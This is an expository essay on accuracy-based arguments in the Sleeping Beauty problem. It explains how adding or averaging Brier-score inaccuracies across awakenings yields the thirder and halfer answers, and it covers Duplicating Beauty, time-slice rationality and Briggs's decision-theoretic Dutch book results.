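# Kierland and Monton's accuracy argument about Sleeping Beauty

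## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the two calculations

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a person wakes without knowing what day it is and must work out how confident she should be that a certain coin lands Heads. Philosophers have defended two main answers, 1/3 and 1/2. In *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (in print March 2005), Kierland and Monton (2003) ask which answer would leave her opinions closest to the truth. They find that the result depends on whether one adds up her errors or averages them, and they regard both methods as permissible.

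### The puzzle and its two answers

On Sunday researchers put Beauty to sleep. On Monday they wake her, then give her a drug that puts her back to sleep and makes her forget waking. Then they toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they let her keep sleeping, and if it lands Tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. On Sunday her credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in Heads was 1/2. What should it be when she wakes on Monday?

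The problem entered the philosophical literature through Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker and the first examples of the kind to unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. He argues that Beauty's credence in Heads on waking should be 1/3. She is in one of three predicaments: Heads and Monday, Tails and Monday, or Tails and Tuesday. The two Tails predicaments feel exactly alike and belong to the same course of events, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, and she should not expect a fair coin that has yet to be tossed to favour one side. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as likely as Tails-and-Monday, so all three predicaments are equally likely and each gets 1/3. Elga also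 mentions a simpler reason for 1/3, which is that over many repetitions of the experiment, about a third of the wakings would occur in runs where the coin landed Heads.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. He assumed that only new relevant evidence can change a credence, a premise that Monton (2002) quotes and disputes in *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*. Lewis argued that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so waking up gives her no evidence about the coin, and her credence should not change. People who accept Elga's answer are called thirders, and people who accept Lewis's are called halfers.

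Elga agrees that Beauty learns nothing new about which course of events is actual. He holds that her credence should change anyway, because what day it is has become relevant to her opinion about the coin. If it is Tuesday, the coin must have landed Tails.

### Self-location and forgetting

Beauty could know every fact about the history of the world, including how the coin landed, and still not know whether today is Monday or Tuesday. Philosophers call a belief about what day it is now self-locating, because it concerns the believer's own place in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the idea with John Perry's story of an amnesiac lost in a library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the building, but no matter how much he reads, he still does not know who or where he is.

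Many philosophers represent such beliefs by dividing possibilities more finely than usual. An uncentred world is a complete way things might be. A centred world is an uncentred world together with a person and a time within it. Beauty's case involves two relevant uncentred worlds, Heads and Tails. While she is awake, it involves three relevant kinds of centred world, which are Elga's three predicaments.

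This finer division causes trouble for conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for updating beliefs. Under this rule, someone who learns evidence E should set her new credence in any claim to her old credence in that claim given E. Conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1 or raise a credence of 0, which is harmless for a claim whose truth does not change, such as "the atomic number of lead is 82". But on Sunday Beauty is certain that today is Sunday and has zero credence that it is Monday or Tuesday, so conditionalizing on new evidence could never lead her to divide her credence between Monday and Tuesday. According to the encyclopedia, by 2022 there was general agreement that the rule needs to be amended or supplemented for self-locating beliefs, but not about how.

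Forgetting raises a second difficulty, because conditionalization describes how to respond to gaining evidence but not to losing it. Monton gives the example of Fred, who wakes in a windowless room, sees that his clock reads 11 a.m. and becomes confident that it is light outside. He then drops the clock and, in the confusion, forgets whether it read a.m. or p.m. He should now be less confident that it is light, although he has learned nothing that counts against it. Lewis's premise is therefore false as it stands, because losing evidence can also change a credence.

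It is less clear whether Beauty on Monday is like Fred. Elga says she has suffered no mishap, since the researchers give her the drug only after the first waking. Monton replies that she knew what day it was on Sunday and does not on Monday, and that this counts as forgetting. In 2002 he held that her forgetting justifies the move to 1/3, but he acknowledged that he had not argued for that number directly. The example of Fred shows that a credence may change without new evidence, but it does not show how much Beauty's should change.

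Kierland and Monton distinguish losing information about which world one is in from losing information about where one is within it, and they focus on the second. Where conditionalization gives no guidance, they propose falling back on the more general aim of having credences that are as accurate as possible.

### Measuring inaccuracy

A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so its accuracy must be a matter of degree. Kierland and Monton explain this by distinguishing guesses from estimates. It would be silly to guess that someone has 3.5 children, but 3.5 may be a very good estimate, because an estimate is meant to be close, and being exactly right has no special value. They treat a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

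To measure how far off the estimate is, they use the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who published on the checking of probability forecasts in 1950:

inaccuracy = (truth value − credence)²

A credence of 0.7 in a true claim has an inaccuracy of 0.09, and the same credence in a false claim has an inaccuracy of 0.49. Someone who does not know whether the claim is true can still work out an expected inaccuracy, by weighting the two possible scores by their chances. Kierland and Monton's example is a coin with a 2/3 chance of Heads. If Alice has credence 1/2 in Heads, her expected inaccuracy is

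2/3 × (1 − 1/2)² + 1/3 × (0 − 1/2)² = 1/4.

If she moves to a credence of 2/3, it falls to

2/3 × (1 − 2/3)² + 1/3 × (0 − 2/3)² = 2/9.

For a claim with chance p, the expected Brier score of a credence x is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term doesn't depend on x, and the second is zero only when x equals p, so p is the credence with the best expected score.

Kierland and Monton square the difference between truth value and credence because the simpler linear score, |truth value − credence|, favours extreme opinions. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain has an 80% chance. With a credence of 0.8 in rain, her expected linear score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. With a credence of 1, it is only 0.2. Since lower scores are better, she would expect to do better by being certain of rain. In general, if she thinks the chance of rain is p and has credence x, her expected linear score is p + (1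 − 2p)x. This is a straight line in x, so it is lowest at x = 1 if p is above 1/2 and at x = 0 if p is below 1/2. If p is exactly 1/2, every credence has the same expected score. Under the Brier score, she expects 0.16 from a credence of 0.8 and 0.2 from certainty, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia, *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, gives a further reason to be suspicious of the linear measure. Suppose that exactly one of three claims is true. Someone who gives each claim a credence of 1/3 has a total linear inaccuracy score of 4/3. Someone who gives each a credence of 0, which is incoherent, has a score of 1. The linear measure therefore counts the incoherent person as more accurate whichever claim is true.

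The property that the linear score lacks is strict propriety. Write s(x, 1) for the inaccuracy of credence x in a true claim and s(x, 0) for its inaccuracy in a false one. The scoring rule s is strictly proper if, for every probability p, the expected inaccuracy

p·s(x, 1) + (1 − p)·s(x, 0)

is lowest at x = p and nowhere else. Statisticians use the same idea to keep forecasters honest: in the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, where high scores are good, a forecaster does best in expectation by issuing the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and does strictly worse with any other.

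Philosophers now usually assume strict propriety when they argue from accuracy, but they still debate its justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes one defence, from James Joyce. For any coherent set of credences, there could be evidence that makes it the only rational one to have, such as the news that those credences match the objective chances. If some other set looked at least as good on an accuracy measure, that measure would permit a person to abandon the only rational credences. Alan Hájek has objected that not every set of credences could be a set of chances. This worry may be sharpest for self-locating claims, since it is odd to speak of the chance that today is Monday. But it has little force here, because Kierland and Monton score only Beauty's credence in Heads, and the outcomes of a coin toss clearly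 have chances.

### Adding and averaging

Suppose now that Alice holds her opinion about the biased coin during two separate periods. Kierland and Monton speak of two temporal parts of her, but only for convenience, and they take no stand on how people persist through time. One can add or average the two inaccuracies. If her credence is 1/2 both times, the expected total is 1/2 and the expected average is 1/4. The choice does not affect what she should believe, because the total is always twice the average, so both are lowest at the same credence, 2/3.

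This relation breaks down for Beauty because the number of periods depends on the coin. She wakes once in the Heads world and twice in the Tails world. Let h be her credence in Heads on waking, which must be the same each time because she can't tell the awakenings apart. Her inaccuracy is (1 − h)² at the Heads awakening and h² at each Tails awakening. The coin is fair, so each world gets a weight of 1/2.

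The expected total inaccuracy is

½(1 − h)² + ½(h² + h²) = ½ − h + (3/2)h².

The slope of this curve is 3h − 1, which is zero at h = 1/3. Since the curve bends upwards, its minimum is there.

The expected average inaccuracy is

½(1 − h)² + ½ × ½(h² + h²) = ½ − h + h².

Here the slope is 2h − 1, and the minimum is at h = 1/2. These are the scores of the two rival answers:

| Credence in Heads | Inaccuracy at the Heads awakening | Inaccuracy at each Tails awakening | Expected total | Expected average |
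|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The table shows where the disagreement comes from. If Beauty moves from 1/2 down to 1/3, she loses 7/36 in accuracy if the coin lands Heads and gains 5/36 at each of the two awakenings if it lands Tails. The move is worth making if the two gains are added, since 10/36 is more than the loss, but not if they are averaged, since 5/36 is less. Scoring her credence in Tails instead would give the same results, because a coherent credence in Tails is always off by as much as the matching credence in Heads.

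The same reasoning covers other coins and other numbers of awakenings. Let the chance of Heads be q, and let the researchers wake Beauty once after Heads and N times after Tails. The expected total is then q(1 − h)² + (1 − q)Nh², with its minimum at

h = q / (q + (1 − q)N).

The expected average is q(1 − h)² + (1 − q)h², which is lowest at h = q, the coin's chance of Heads, whatever the value of N. The value of h that minimizes the expected total is the long-run share of awakenings that follow Heads, which is the number that Elga's repeated experiment suggests. The two answers agree when N = 1. With a fair coin and a thousand Tails awakenings, minimizing the total gives 1/1001, while minimizing the average gives 1/2. Even if the coin has a 90% chance of Heads, minimizing the total with a thousand Tails awakenings gives slightly under 1%.

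### Beyond the Brier score

Kierland and Monton worked only with the Brier score, and one might suspect that 1/3 and 1/2 owe something to the squaring. They do not. Glauber de Bona (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty: an accuracy-based approach*, proves that the result holds for every strictly proper scoring rule. The proof needs no calculus. With any rule s, the expected total inaccuracy is

½·s(h, 1) + ½·2s(h, 0) = (3/2) × [⅓·s(h, 1) + ⅔·s(h, 0)].

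The factor of 3/2 multiplies every score equally, so it does not affect which h is best. The expression in the brackets is the expected inaccuracy of h for a claim with probability 1/3. If s is strictly proper, only h = 1/3 minimises it, by definition. The expected average is ½·s(h, 1) + ½·s(h, 0), which is the expected inaccuracy for a claim with probability 1/2, so only h = 1/2 minimises it. The same argument applies to the general formula, if one divides by q + (1 − q)N where de Bona divides by 3/2.

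The proof works only if the scoring rule is strictly proper. With the linear score, the expected total is ½(1 − h) + h, or ½ + ½h. This is lowest at h = 0, so Beauty should be certain of Tails when she wakes. The expected average is ½ for every h, so all credences would be equally good.

So the answer depends on how we combine the inaccuracies of the two Tails awakenings, and not on which strictly proper rule we use. If the combined inaccuracy is m times the inaccuracy of one awakening, the best credence in Heads is 1/(1 + m). This is 1/3 if we add the inaccuracies (m = 2) and 1/2 if we average them (m = 1). De Bona mentions another method, which is to treat the Monday and Tuesday inaccuracies as the two coordinates of a vector and take its Euclidean length. Then m is √2, and Beauty's credence in Heads should be about 0.41.

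## Whether both answers are permissible

### The case for each goal

Kierland and Monton suggest that someone who favours using total error would say that Beauty should care about every opinion she holds. If the coin lands Tails, she has an opinion about it on two days, and an error on Tuesday matters as much as one on Monday. She wants her opinions taken together to be as accurate as possible, so she should add up the errors.

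Someone who favours the average would say that Beauty, as a believer, should care only about the opinion she has now. She wants to minimize the inaccuracy of that opinion, but she does not know which awakening this is. Her best guess at its expected inaccuracy is therefore the expected average inaccuracy over all the awakenings this might be.

Kierland and Monton find neither line of reasoning conclusive. They note that intelligent people still disagree about a fairly simple puzzle. They allow that one side may just be wrong, but they prefer to conclude that thirders and halfers have different epistemic goals and that a rational person may adopt either goal. In a footnote they compare this with Newcomb's problem, where rival decision theories also support different answers. The continuing disagreement is weak evidence for their view, since people would also keep disagreeing if one side had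 made a mistake that was hard to find.

Kierland and Monton do not accept every answer, however. If someone tells Beauty it is Monday, she has only one opinion to score in each world, so her total and average inaccuracy are the same, and the expected value of both is lowest at a credence of 1/2 in Heads. Her credence therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if she minimizes total inaccuracy, and stays at 1/2 if she minimizes the average. Double halfers defend the second pattern. Lewisian halfers agree with Lewis that her credence should rise from 1/2 to 2/3, because she has ruled out one of the Tails awakenings. Kierland and Monton call 2/3 implausible, though they admit they have no conclusive argument against it. Lewis reached it by conditionalization, which they think is sometimes the wrong rule for self-locating beliefs.

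### The weights behind the average

The argument for averaging is weaker than it looks. In the Tails world Beauty's inaccuracy is h² on both days, so it makes no difference to her score which day it is. What matters is how the coin landed. If she gives the Heads world a weight of w, the expected inaccuracy of her present opinion is

w(1 − h)² + (1 − w)h²,

which is lowest at h = w. Kierland and Monton set w at 1/2, the coin's chance of Heads. But a thirder thinks on waking that the three possible awakenings are equally likely. Weighting them by her own credences, she gets

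⅓(1 − h)² + ⅓h² + ⅓h² = ⅓(1 − h)² + ⅔h²,

which is lowest at h = 1/3. She too cares only about the opinion she has now. By her reckoning, a credence of 1/3 has an expected inaccuracy of 2/9 and a credence of 1/2 has one of 1/4. A halfer's figures are 5/18 and 1/4. Each of them expects her own credence to do better. Concern for one's present opinion therefore leads to 1/2 only if waking leaves the weights of the two worlds unchanged, and that is just what thirders deny.

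Builes (2020), in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, comes close to this point in a footnote. He says the expected inaccuracy of one's present opinion is an average over the possible awakenings, weighted by one's credence in each. He uses this only to ask how Beauty should weight the two Tails awakenings against each other, and he weights the worlds themselves by the coin's chances. A thirder who applied his footnote to all three awakenings would arrive at the sum above.

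Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, works out a similar sum while criticising a different argument for averaging. In this version of the story, Beauty has a lucid dream on both days, before the researchers either wake her or let her sleep on. While dreaming, she gives a credence of 1/4 to each combination of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday. Waking rules out the combination of Heads and Tuesday. The other three still have equal weights, so her expected accuracy is highest if her credence in Heads is 1/3.

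A halfer may answer that Beauty knows the coin is fair and should match her credence to its chance. Philosophers who accept such a rule usually make an exception for inadmissible evidence, which bears on the outcome other than through its chance, as a glimpse of the landed coin would. According to Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Wilhelm and Lando on centred credence and chance*, thirders usually reply that Beauty has inadmissible evidence when she wakes.

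Another option is to take the weights from Beauty's credences on Sunday, when everyone agrees that her credence in Heads is 1/2. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz 2025) does this and contrasts it with Kierland and Monton's use of chance. But on Sunday Beauty is judging opinions she will have later, one if the coin lands Heads and two if it lands Tails, so she again has to choose between adding and averaging their inaccuracies.

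The credence that minimizes total inaccuracy also depends on how the worlds are weighted. If a thirder weighted them by her waking credences and also added the two Tails errors, she would minimize ⅓(1 − h)² + ⅔ × 2h², where h is her credence in Heads. The minimum is at h = 1/5, because she has counted the extra awakening twice. Adding the errors supports 1/3 only if each world keeps its original weight of 1/2.

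### Duplicating Beauty

Kierland and Monton are less permissive when the second credence belongs to someone else. In their Duplicating Beauty case, God tells Beauty on Sunday that he will toss a fair coin at midnight. He will do nothing if it lands Heads, but if it lands Tails he will create an exact duplicate of her on an exact duplicate of Earth. On Monday she cannot tell whether she is the original, and the question is what her credence in Heads should be.

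As before, adding the inaccuracies of Beauty and her possible duplicate gives 1/3, and averaging them gives 1/2. But here Kierland and Monton accept only 1/2. They argue that a believer should try to make her own beliefs accurate, and should not make them less accurate for the sake of other people's. Since she does not know which of the two people she is, she should average over both. In Sleeping Beauty, both Tails awakenings are hers, so she may take both into account.

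This removes one reason for answering 1/3, but a thirder has another. Suppose Beauty thinks she is equally likely to be the original after Heads, the original after Tails, or the duplicate. Answering 1/3 then minimizes the expected inaccuracy of her own opinion, so she gives up none of her own expected accuracy for anyone else's. To exclude this answer, Kierland and Monton need a reason why Beauty should not weight the possibilities equally.

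Kierland and Monton change the number of duplicates. If God creates 999 of them after Tails, Beauty might be any of 1,000 people in the Tails world, but only one in the Heads world. Counting these possibilities equally gives a credence in Heads of 1/1001 (the 2003 preprint prints 1/1000). The credence stays low even if the coin is heavily biased towards Heads, as it does when one person wakes a thousand times.

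Kierland and Monton's next example is the hypothesis S that the world is constantly splitting into duplicates, with a billion after one second, a billion from each of those after the next, and so on. They give S a very low credence, but not zero, partly because one version of many-worlds quantum mechanics is such a hypothesis. If someone who counts duplicates in the thirder's way starts with a credence of one in a trillion, her credence will rise to about one in a thousand after one second. After two seconds she will think the odds are a million to one in favour of S, although she has observed nothing that bears on it.

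Frank Arntzenius, who defends 1/3 in Duplicating Beauty, told Kierland and Monton that his prior credence in S was zero, so no amount of splitting would lead him to raise it by conditionalization. They reply that zero is unreasonable. If God told everyone that S was true, we would want to become more confident of it, and someone who began at zero could not.

This is a good objection to Arntzenius, but other thirders can draw on existing work to answer it. Alastair Wilson, whom Builes cites, argued in 2014 that it matters crucially whether a chance process settles the question. A chance process settles how a coin lands, but not which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. Wilson's distinction does not help with the 999 duplicates, though, or with a case that Hannes Leitgeb described in 2010. In Leitgeb's case, a quantum event just after the Big Bang had a 1/2 chance of making the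 universe repeat its history for ever and a 1/2 chance of making it expand for ever. Leitgeb argues that thirders must be certain of the endless repetition.

Kierland and Monton's own position permits a similar result when only one person is involved. If the researchers wake Beauty a thousand times after Tails, all the opinions are hers, and minimizing expected total inaccuracy again leads to a credence in Heads of 1/1001. Anyone who rejects that number in Duplicating Beauty because it is so extreme should be uneasy about permitting it here.

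They also describe a case in which Beauty has a moral reason to prefer 1/3. On the Monday afternoon after the duplication, she and any duplicate will each suffer pain equal to their inaccuracy about Heads. Beauty is a utilitarian who wants as little pain in the world as possible. If she could choose her Monday credence on Sunday, she should choose 1/3, which minimizes the expected total pain. Kierland and Monton do not find this troubling, since ethical and epistemic goals can conflict.

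One could tell the same story about Sleeping Beauty, with pain after each awakening. All the pain would be hers, so she would have a selfish reason to choose 1/3. Adding up one's errors might therefore be a practical goal rather than an epistemic one, even in the original problem. Kierland and Monton count it as epistemic because all the opinions belong to the same person.

### Builes's argument from personal identity

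Richard Pettigrew also looked for a way to choose between the goals in an unpublished manuscript, *Self-Locating Belief and the Goal of Accuracy*, which Builes quotes. Pettigrew had neither seen nor been able to construct an argument for one over the other. Both measures of inaccuracy seemed worth minimizing, so a successful argument would have to explain why the appeal of one was misleading. Pettigrew thought this difficult but did not say it was impossible.

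Builes tries to supply such an argument. It starts from time-slice rationality, a view that Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defended in 2015. A time-slice is a person at a moment, much like one of Kierland and Monton's temporal parts. In Hedden's formulation the view has two parts:

- **Synchronicity:** what you ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what you believe at other times.
- **Impartiality:** your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your reasoning as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

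One motive for the view is that personal identity is unclear in some cases, such as teletransportation or partial brain transplants. It would be strange if we had to settle who is who in these cases before we could say what anyone should believe. Builes draws most heavily on this idea that rational requirements should not refer to personal identity over time.

He compares Sleeping Beauty with his own version of Duplicating Beauty. Beauty wakes on Monday, and that night someone tosses a coin. If it lands Tails, a perfect duplicate of her wakes on Tuesday. As in Sleeping Beauty, there is one awakening if the coin lands Heads and two if it lands Tails, and she cannot tell them apart. The only relevant difference is that the Tuesday awakening belongs to another person.

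Builes takes the total goal to be minimizing one's own total inaccuracy. In Sleeping Beauty this gives 1/3. In the duplication case Beauty has only one awakening whichever way the coin lands, so her expected total is ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is lowest when h is 1/2. Someone with this goal therefore gives different answers to two problems that differ only in who is identical to whom, which time-slice rationality forbids. Someone who minimizes average inaccuracy gives 1/2 in both. Builes concludes that anyone who accepts time-slice rationality should minimize the average, and so be a double halfer.

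Builes supports averaging with an analogy from ethics. One world contains three people with 10, 20 and 30 units of well-being, and another contains two people with 25 each. The first has the higher total, 60 against 50, but the second has the higher average, 25 against 20. Someone who did not know which person she would be, and who cared only about herself, would prefer the second world. In the same way, he says, someone who cares only about her present accuracy should average over the time-slices she might be. The analogy concerns how to value each world, not how likely Beauty should think each world is when she wakes, so it does not answer the thirder who weights the three awakenings equally.

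The usual objection to double halfing is that Beauty's credence in Heads should go up when she learns that it is Monday, as Elga and Lewis both assumed. Builes replies that this is a requirement on how her credences at different times relate to each other, and that believers in time-slice rationality recognise no basic requirements of that kind. He adds, following Nick Bostrom, that when someone tells her the day, she also loses some evidence, namely that no one has told her.

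Michael Titelbaum raises a different objection, which concerns only what Beauty believes at one moment. Suppose the researchers toss another fair coin on Tuesday, with no effect on the experiment. On waking, a double halfer who divides her credence in Tails equally between the two days gives 1/2 to Heads and Monday and 1/4 to each Tails awakening. Her credence that today's coin lands Heads is then 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, although she knows that both coins are fair. Builes grants that this is a strong objection to halfers whose main aim is to match their credences to the chances. He says that his own motive is to keep personal identity out of epistemology, and that an odd credence in a purely self-locating claim is not very embarrassing. But he uses the first coin's chance to weight the two worlds, so he has to explain why chance should govern Beauty's credence that the first coin lands Heads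 but not her credence that today's coin does.

### What a defender of the total can say

Someone who defends minimizing total inaccuracy could include other people's inaccuracies in the total. If Beauty adds the inaccuracies of all the people and times that she might be, she gets 1/3 in both Sleeping Beauty and Duplicating Beauty, and personal identity plays no part in the calculation. Builes's comparison is an objection only to adding up one's own errors. But the defender then has to accept the results about splitting worlds and endless repetition, which Builes thinks many thirders will want to avoid, and also has to explain why Beauty should care about other people's errors.

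One can also accept time-slice rationality and be a thirder without adding anything. Schwarz argues that Beauty's present evidence supports Heads to degree 1/3. Her knowledge of the experiment equally supports the four combinations of coin and day, and being awake rules out Heads and Tuesday. This reasoning uses only what she knows now and does not involve personal identity. Schwarz thinks 1/3 would be the right answer if her present evidence alone determined what she should believe. He says that anyone who resists the arguments for this would probably have to deny that ordinary Bayesian reasoning applies to self-locating claims, and he names Builes among those who have suggested that it doesn't.

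The premise is open to doubt. Schwarz rejects time-slice rationality because he thinks that it is better to keep information than to lose it, and that a rational person's earlier beliefs therefore constrain her later ones. He also denies that this commits him to any theory of personal identity. His account relies on which later belief states result from updating an earlier one, whether or not they belong to the same person. Schwarz is a halfer, so he does not support the total goal, but his view shows that one can leave personal identity out of the matter without accepting Synchronicity.

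Builes expects some readers to reject his premise, and he uses another case to show the problems they would face. After Tails, a neurosurgeon replaces some percentage of Beauty's body with duplicate parts before the Tuesday awakening. If the surgeon replaces nothing, the case is Sleeping Beauty, and if he replaces everything, Builes takes the person who wakes on Tuesday to be someone else. At some percentage in between, Beauty may not know whether that person would be her. If the right credence depends on the facts about identity, she may be unable to follow the rule. If it depends on her beliefs about identity, she will sometimes need a credence between 1/3 and 1/2.

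If Beauty's credence that the Tuesday person is her is 1/2, Builes averages the two answers and gets 5/12. Minimizing her expected total inaccuracy in fact gives 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, because the expected number of opinions she holds if the coin lands Tails is 1.5. Builes then imagines that she spends the morning reading philosophy journals, and her credence that the Tuesday person would be her falls to 1/4. Her best credence in Heads is now 1/(1 + 1.25) = 4/9. Builes objects that nobody should be able to learn about a coin toss by reading about the metaphysics of personal identity. His own figures differ from these, but his objection does not depend on them.

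A defender of minimizing total inaccuracy can reply that Beauty has learned nothing about the coin from the journals. They have changed her view of how many of her opinions will be wrong if it landed Tails, and that number affects the total. But the defender must then accept that a credence can rightly change when the evidence about the coin has not. That is hard to reconcile with Kierland and Monton's starting point that a credence is an estimate of whether a claim is true.

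## Briggs: the choice depends on one's decision theory

Kierland and Monton make their comparison with Newcomb's problem in one sentence of a footnote. In that problem, you may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news would be that you had done them. Taking only the closed box ranks higher, because doing so is strong evidence that the box holds $1 million. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about. Taking both boxes ranks higher, because your choice cannot change what is already in them and taking both gets you an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box holds.

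Kierland and Monton do not say whether either answer to Sleeping Beauty fits a particular decision theory. In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (2009), Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should minimize expected total inaccuracy and answer 1/3, while evidential decision theorists should minimize expected average inaccuracy and answer 1/2. If Briggs is right, a person's decision theory commits her to one of these goals. Briggs followed this work with a chapter called *Putting a Value on Beauty* in 2010.

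### Expected inaccuracy without chances

Kierland and Monton define expected inaccuracy using objective chances. Briggs thinks this is on the right track but has three objections. First, a person may have inadmissible evidence, such as a trustworthy oracle's word that a certain carbon-14 atom will decay within three months. Second, she may not know the chances, as Kierland and Monton admit, and then she cannot use the definition. The third objection matters most for Beauty. Chances belong to uncentred worlds, but her credences on waking are spread over centred ones, so the definition does not determine how to weight two awakenings in the same world.

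Briggs's repair divides Beauty's beliefs into two parts. U(W) is the credence she would endorse in an uncentred world W from a "view from nowhere", and N(W) is the number of centres in W (persons and times) that she might now occupy. When she learns something, she conditionalizes U on what it implies about the world and adjusts N to fit. When she wakes, U is 1/2 for both Heads and Tails, and N is 1 for Heads and 2 for Tails.

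U can reflect the oracle's testimony, and Beauty can consult U even when she does not know the chances. When she does know them and has no inadmissible evidence, U matches them. To deal with the remaining objection, Briggs assigns each centred world the full U of the uncentred world it belongs to. Adding the inaccuracies weighted by these values gives the expected total inaccuracy. Dividing each weighted inaccuracy by N(W) before adding gives the expected average.

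### The two rules

Let C(A) be the credence that Beauty should have in a claim A about the uncentred world. Briggs formulates two general rules:

Halfer Rule: C(A) = U(A)

Thirder Rule: C(A) = [sum of U(W)N(W) over the worlds where A is true] / [sum of U(W)N(W) over all worlds]

When Beauty wakes, the Thirder Rule gives Heads a credence of (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 2), or 1/3. Once she learns that it is Monday, each world has only one centre, and both rules give 1/2. The Halfer Rule therefore fits the view of double halfers such as Builes, but not Lewis's view.

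Each rule follows from one of the two goals. Let x be Beauty's credence in a particular world W. Her inaccuracy about W is (1 − x)² at every centre in W and x² at every centre elsewhere. Write k for U(W)N(W), and t for the sum of such products over all the worlds she considers possible. Her expected total inaccuracy is

k(1 − x)² + (t − k)x².

The derivative with respect to x is 2tx − 2k, which is zero at x = k/t. This is the Thirder Rule for a single world, and adding up the worlds where A is true gives the rule for A. If she averages, the N(W) centres in each world are each divided by N(W), so the numbers of centres cancel out. Her expected average inaccuracy is

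U(W)(1 − x)² + (1 − U(W))x².

Here the derivative is 2x − 2U(W), which is zero at x = U(W), as the Halfer Rule requires. Both curves bend upwards, so both points are minima.

### Causes and evidence of error

To choose between the measures, Briggs extends the idea behind proper scoring rules, which is that a measure of inaccuracy should not reward people for credences that their evidence does not support. Whether a measure rewards such credences depends on what one counts as the penalty for an error.

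A causal decision theorist penalizes an error only for what it causes. Being wrong about the coin at one awakening does not cause Beauty to be wrong at another, so Briggs concludes that her inaccuracy at each awakening should count in full. If Beauty instead averaged her inaccuracy across awakenings, an error at a Tails awakening would count half as much as the same error at the Heads awakening, and she would have an incentive to believe in Tails too weakly.

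An evidential decision theorist also considers what her error is evidence of. Beauty cannot tell the awakenings apart, so an inaccurate credence now is decisive evidence that she has an equally inaccurate one at any other awakening in the same world. Since each error in the Tails world is already evidence of a second, adding the errors up as well would give her an incentive to believe in Tails too strongly. Briggs concludes that each uncentred world should count the same, however many awakenings it contains.

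Both conclusions, like Kierland and Monton's case for averaging, depend on where the weights come from. A causal halfer who weights each awakening by her waking credence in it stays at 1/2, and an evidential thirder who weights each world by her waking credence in it stays at 1/3. Each would need a separate argument that the weights should come from U.

### Hitchcock's bets

Briggs's argument about betting does not have this gap, because Beauty works out the value of a bet from her waking credences. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time, although together they guarantee her a loss. Briggs requires that she would still accept them if she knew the bookie's whole plan, since a dishonest bookie can take money from anyone. Joseph Halpern's bets against thirders fail this test because they guarantee a loss only if the bookie makes his second offer on Monday and not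 on Tuesday. If Beauty knew that, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday and refuse.

Christopher Hitchcock's 2004 bets against halfers pass this test. His bookie sleeps and wakes when Beauty does and forgets what she forgets, so he has to offer the same bet at every awakening. The table gives Beauty's gains and losses in dollars.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
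| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

To a halfer, Sunday's bet looks fair. Whether she will accept the bet at each awakening depends on her decision theory, as Frank Arntzenius pointed out in 2002. If she is a causal decision theorist, she considers only the effect of accepting now, which is to gain $10 if the coin landed Heads and lose $10 if it landed Tails. With a credence of 1/2 in each, she considers the bet fair and will take it if offered a few extra cents. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every awakening. She would then gain $10 after Heads and lose $20 after Tails, an expected loss of $5, so she refuses the bet and avoids a sure loss.

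Briggs also constructs a Dutch book against evidential thirders. On Sunday Beauty is offered a bet that wins $15 on Heads and loses $15 on Tails. At each awakening she is offered a bet that loses $20 on Heads and wins $5 on Tails. An evidential thirder values the waking bet at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0, because she expects to win it twice if the coin landed Tails. If the bets are made slightly more favorable, she will accept them all and lose about $5 however the coin lands.

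Briggs proves that the other two combinations, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer, are safe from Dutch books provided that the agent conditionalizes U. If a bet offered at every awakening pays X(W) each time in world W, both will accept it when the sum of U(W)N(W)X(W) over all worlds is above zero. For the thirder, the factor N(W) comes from her credences. For the halfer, it comes from the payoff, since she expects to make the same bet N(W) times. They accept exactly the same bets, so their betting doesn't reveal which of them has a credence of 1/3. The proof compares anyone who bets this way with an imaginary person who bets only once in each world, for suitably larger stakes, and uses an earlier result of Paul Teller's about such bettors.

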